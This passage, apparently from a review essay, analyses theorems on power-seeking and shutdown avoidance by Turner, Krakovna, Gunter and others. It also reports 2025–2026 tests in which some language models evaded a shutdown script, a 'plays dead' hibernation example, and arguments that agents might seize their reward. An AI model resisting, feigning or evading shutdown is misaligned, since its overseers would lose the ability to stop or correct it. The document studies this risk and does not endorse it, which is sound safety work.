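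Turner and Tadepalli replace optimality with a weaker property. Their agent is any rule that takes a goal parameter θ, such as a list of utilities, and returns the probability p of each outcome. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes. The rule is retargetable from A to B if there is a permutation φ of the parameter that turns every case favouring A into one favouring B:

if p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), then p(B | φ·θ) > p(A | φ·θ).

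Every orbit then has at least as many members that favour B as members that favour A. If there are n such permutations and their results never coincide, the n/(n + 1) count follows. The proof doesn't require the rule to choose well.

In the three-outcome version of Pac-Man, staying alive is best for four of the six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0. The table applies four decision rules to those six assignments.

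| Decision rule | Assignments that make survival more likely than death | Retargetable from death to survival |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the outcome with the highest utility | 4 of 6 | Yes |
| Choose the outcome with the lowest utility | 4 of 6 | Yes |
| Choose an outcome at random | 6 of 6 | Yes, trivially |
| Always choose death | 0 of 6 | No |

An agent that works against its own utilities survives as often as one that maximises them. Mistakes can also make survival more likely. Suppose two of the three possible outcomes involve survival, and an agent picks the best outcome with probability q and otherwise picks one of the three at random. If q is below 1/4, the agent is more likely to survive than to die even when death has the highest utility.

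Turner and Tadepalli call the last rule "stubborn". A system that shuts down whenever its operators ask, whatever its other goals, would be stubborn in the same way. Its designers would want changes to its goal parameter to change its tasks but not its response to a shutdown request. The theorem does not show how hard it is to build a system with both properties.

### What the agent chooses between

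In Montezuma's Revenge, the adventure game that Turner and Tadepalli use as their main example, the player begins on a platform and can go up, down, left or right, or jump. They suppose that the player will die unless it goes down. An agent that compares only the rewards attached to the first action will choose one of the other four actions, and die, in four fifths of each orbit of five different rewards. An agent that compares rewards attached to the screen it sees after 1,000 steps will usually go down, because a living player can reach far more screens. Both agents are retargetable, but most reward assignments lead to survival only for the second, which chooses among distant outcomes.

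A learning program can compare distant outcomes only if it can find them. DQN, a deep reinforcement learning method from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the first room of the game, so its policies stay there whatever rewards the designers assign to items in other rooms. Go-Explore, a later method that explores much better, can find those items and learn to collect them. Turner and Tadepalli therefore treat retargetability as a property of the training process, and power-seeking as a property of the policy it produces.

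Turner and Tadepalli (2022) speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, since a method that can train an agent for many tasks must respond to changes in the reward. On this view, the agents of 2022 were not dangerous because they could not learn the long sequences of actions needed to resist their designers, and better methods would weaken this protection. The argument is plausible about capability, but it does not establish which rewards designers will choose.

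### Whether a universal agent is retargetable

Permuting a universal agent's rewards changes its environment, so the environment is the goal parameter for AIμ. Whether AIμ is retargetable then depends on whether the permutations are allowed to change the reward for death.

If death is always worth zero, as Martin and colleagues assume, permutations can exchange only the living rewards. As with the goals built from features, an AIμ whose living rewards are all negative chooses death under every permutation, just as the stubborn rule does. The agent of Theorem 8 is therefore not retargetable away from death unless the reward of death can change too.

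Permuting the rewards of the true environment cannot affect AIXI's first action, because that action depends only on the prior. It can change later actions, but only through the rewards AIXI has seen. Suppose a garden gives a reward of 0.9 per step and the dead state gives 0.3, and someone swaps the two. AIμ would now prefer the dead state. AIXI would observe that the garden gives 0.3, but it could learn the dead state's reward only by entering that state, after which it could not act on the information. AIXI may therefore stay in the garden.

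A policy does not have this limitation while it is being trained. When a ghost catches Pac-Man, the game ends but the training program continues: it records the result, adjusts the network and starts another game. The network can learn from thousands of deaths, so the selection effect that makes a surviving universal agent overconfident does not arise. But permanent shutdown after training leaves nothing to adjust, so the policy's response to it has to come from what the policy learned in other situations.

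### Goals that fit the training data

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) study that step from training to new situations. They call a reward function training-compatible if everything the agent did in training is optimal for it. There are usually many such functions. In the platform game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so a reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the end fitted the data equally well. When the coin was somewhere else, the trained agent ignored it and ran to the end.

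The agent in their theorem meets a new state, in which one action leads to shutdown with certainty and the others lead elsewhere. They assume the following:

- The agent learned a goal in training, and every training-compatible goal was equally likely to be the one.
- There are finitely many states and actions, and no reward is negative.
- The agent cannot get from the new state back to any state it visited in training.
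- The discount rate is high enough for the agent to value repeated visits to at least one state.

The agent receives the shutdown state's reward only once. Suppose that it shuts down under some training-compatible goal, although it could instead reach another state and keep returning to it, for a discounted total of V visits, with V greater than 1. Shutdown must then have the higher reward, since receiving it once is worth more than receiving the other state's reward V times. If the two rewards are swapped, the other state has the higher reward and the agent can still collect it V times, so it no longer shuts down. The swap affects only states that the agent never saw in training, so Krakovna and Kramar conclude that the new goal still fits the training data. With n such states to swap with, the agent avoids shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals.

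The required discount rate depends on distance. If the agent can enter the shutdown state in one step but needs six to reach a place where it can stay, V exceeds 1 when γ is above about 0.755. A higher γ also raises n, because n can then include more distant places.

The proof also seems to need a condition missing from this list. Suppose the agent always walked past a side door to an unvisited room during training. If the swap gives that room a very high reward, walking past it is no longer optimal, so the new goal doesn't fit the training data. The argument works if the agent could not have reached the swapped states from its training states, as when each level of a game is separate.

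### A shutdown state that pays once

In this model the agent receives the shutdown reward only once, which puts the model between the two older ones. A permutation can move the shutdown reward, as in the theorems of Turner and colleagues, but the agent receives nothing afterwards, as in those of Martin and colleagues. A variation on the example with nine living states shows how much this matters. The agent can reach any of the nine in one step and stay there, the discount rate is 0.9, and all rewards that are not fixed are independent uniform draws. The table gives the probability that shutdown is best.

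| What the shutdown state pays | Rewards between 0 and 1 | Rewards between −1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Its reward at every later step | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Its reward once, then nothing | 1 in 10 billion | about 0.65 |
| Nothing at all | 0 | 1 |

An agent that stays in a living state collects ten times that state's reward in total, so when rewards are positive, a single reward from shutdown almost never matches it. When rewards are negative, shutdown is usually best because the agent receives the shutdown penalty once instead of a living penalty forever. Shutdown avoidance therefore depends largely on the assumption that rewards are non-negative, as it does in Theorem 7.

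### From a count to a probability

An orbit can include reward functions that would have made the agent behave differently in training. Krakovna and Kramar keep only those compatible with its training. They also assume that the agent is equally likely to learn each compatible goal, so the share of these goals that lead it to resist shutdown is the probability that the trained agent will resist. The original theorems avoid making such a claim about probability. Krakovna and Kramar's approach answers part of the complaint that permuted goals are irrelevant to an actual agent. But it requires a strong assumption about learning, and Tarsney warns that results that depend on substantial assumptions about an agent's goals give only limited support to claims about convergence.

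In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad disputes the assumption that training places no constraint on unseen states. Under that assumption, an agent that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes is as likely as not to steal an albino snake, because it has never encountered one. He argues that trained systems instead learn to recognise features such as theft, and apply what they learned to new cases that share them. An agent that has learned to honour shutdown requests may likewise honour one in an unfamiliar situation.

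CoinRun supports him on this point. When the coin was moved, the agent ran to the end of the level, a feature that had always accompanied reward, rather than pursuing an arbitrary goal that happened to fit its training. But that was still the wrong feature, so generalising from features does not guarantee that an agent will generalise as its designers hope. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad replies that such failures mostly come from very simple systems and become rarer as training covers more situations. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure, and it refused on moral grounds. The refusal shows that the model can recognise a bad reading of its instructions, but it is weak evidence of what a system would do with the power to act.

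### When an agent goes on accepting shutdown

In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) ask whether an agent that accepts shutdown in one environment will also accept it in a slightly different one. Their shutdown states may include any state that the agent cannot leave and that its operators consider safe. They mention the death-seeking agent of Martin and colleagues as an example of an agent that accepts shutdown, but add that it is not very useful.

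Their first theorem concerns near-optimal policies. Suppose an agent receives a reward of −0.1 for each step it stays on and 0 after shutting down, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. If it never shuts down, its total discounted reward is −1. A policy that scores less than 0.5 below the optimum can delay shutdown, but it must shut down within 11 steps on average. The theorem guarantees that in every sufficiently similar environment, any policy that scores less than 0.25 below the optimum will shut down within 12 steps on average.

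The theorem uses a bisimulation metric to measure similarity. Two states are close if each action earns similar rewards in both and leads with similar probabilities to states that are themselves close. "Sufficiently similar" may mean very similar. In the example, adding 0.2 to the reward for staying on would make it positive, and the agent would never shut down, so the theorem cannot cover a change of that size.

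The theorem also requires that no other state closely resemble shutdown. Gunter and colleagues show why with an agent that "plays dead". They reroute every transition that led to shutdown into a hibernation state, from which the agent can try to escape with a small chance of success at each step. If that chance is one in a thousand, the agent will still look switched off after a hundred steps about 90% of the time, but it will eventually return. In this construction the operators' switch appears to work but no action leads to real shutdown, so the agent is not choosing hibernation over shutdown.

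Even where the guarantee holds, it ensures only that the agent shuts down eventually, and the agent may resist for a while first. Gunter and colleagues also point out that any environment satisfies their definition if every action carries a small chance of shutdown, which few people would accept as a solution.

Their second theorem drops optimality and applies to a fixed policy such as a language model. The model's internal representation of its input, together with facts about the world that the model can't see, serves as the state, and each piece of text it emits is an action. For small enough changes to the environment, the probability of eventual shutdown falls by less than the size of the change multiplied by

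(1/(1 − λ)) × (1 + 1/(1 − λ)) × (number of shutdown states).

Here λ measures how slowly the system leaves the states from which it can still reach shutdown. With one shutdown state and λ = 0.9, the multiplier is 110, so a change of size 0.001 lowers the probability by less than 0.11. At λ = 0.99 the multiplier is 10,100, and the bound for the same change is uninformative because it exceeds 1. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds may be too weak for practical use. They expect the problem to grow as models become better at distinguishing tests from real use, because the model's representations of the two will then be further apart.

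The 2023 and 2024 papers are compatible. Krakovna and Kramar consider situations where nothing from training recurs, while Gunter and colleagues consider situations that closely resemble those already tested. Most real deployments probably fall in between, where neither theorem applies.

### What reward does in training

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) questions a premise of his earlier work. He limits the argument to policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. Suppose people press a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led to that action, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. The robot may later understand that the button produces reward and still not try to press it, because nothing in training strengthened a tendency to seek reward itself.

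Turner argues that selecting policies for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always goes along with it. If the goal is the only red object in the training environment, training favours agents that reach red objects as much as agents that want reward. Some learning algorithms provably converge to an optimal policy, but Turner objects that the proofs depend on conditions that do not hold in the real world, where an AI that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. He concedes that many people care about reward to some degree and that trained agents may too, but he expects it to be a secondary motive. He also allows that some algorithms might produce agents that pursue reward, and says he has not analysed what happens when training starts from a language model.

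Cohen, Hutter and Osborne expect advanced agents to seize control of their reward. Turner disagrees because, although he accepts that AIXI maximises reward, he does not believe that real training produces something like AIXI in the limit. Neither argument settles what training produces.

If Turner is right, the range of rewards still matters, but through its effect on training. Suppose every step of a training episode carries a reward of −1 and the agent can end the episode. Shorter episodes earn higher total rewards, so training makes the agent more likely to end them, much as Theorem 8 would suggest. If the designers change the reward to +1 after training has finished, AIμ, which knows its environment, would choose to live, but the trained policy would keep ending its episodes because training no longer updates it.

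In May 2023, Turner added a note to an older post on the theorems, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He objects to the role it gives reward functions. A robot that cares about clearing rubbish rather than reward can still clear more rubbish by staying on. Turner also quotes Quintin Pope's remark that an AI might want to control the button just to keep others from changing its values. The theorems could therefore apply to the goals an agent has learned, as Krakovna and Kramar assume, but applying them this way requires an account of how training produces those goals.

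### Shutdown tests on language models

Thorstad reviews results from 2025 and 2026 in which some leading language models resisted shutdown in artificial settings. Their behaviour depended heavily on their instructions. Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models avoided shutdown in about nine runs out of ten. An instruction to comply almost eliminated shutdown avoidance in two of them but not in the third. A team at Google DeepMind found that explaining how to comply, or why, eliminated it in the three models they tested. These results neither confirm nor refute either set of theorems. Nobody can check whether the conditions of Martin and colleagues hold, because nobody knows whether the models' policies are optimal for any reward function,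 or what reward such a function would assign to shutdown. The theorems of Turner and colleagues compare many possible goals and allow any particular agent to avoid shutdown or accept it. A model may also have kept working because its first instruction was to finish the problems, and neither theory covers an agent that must decide which of two instructions takes priority.
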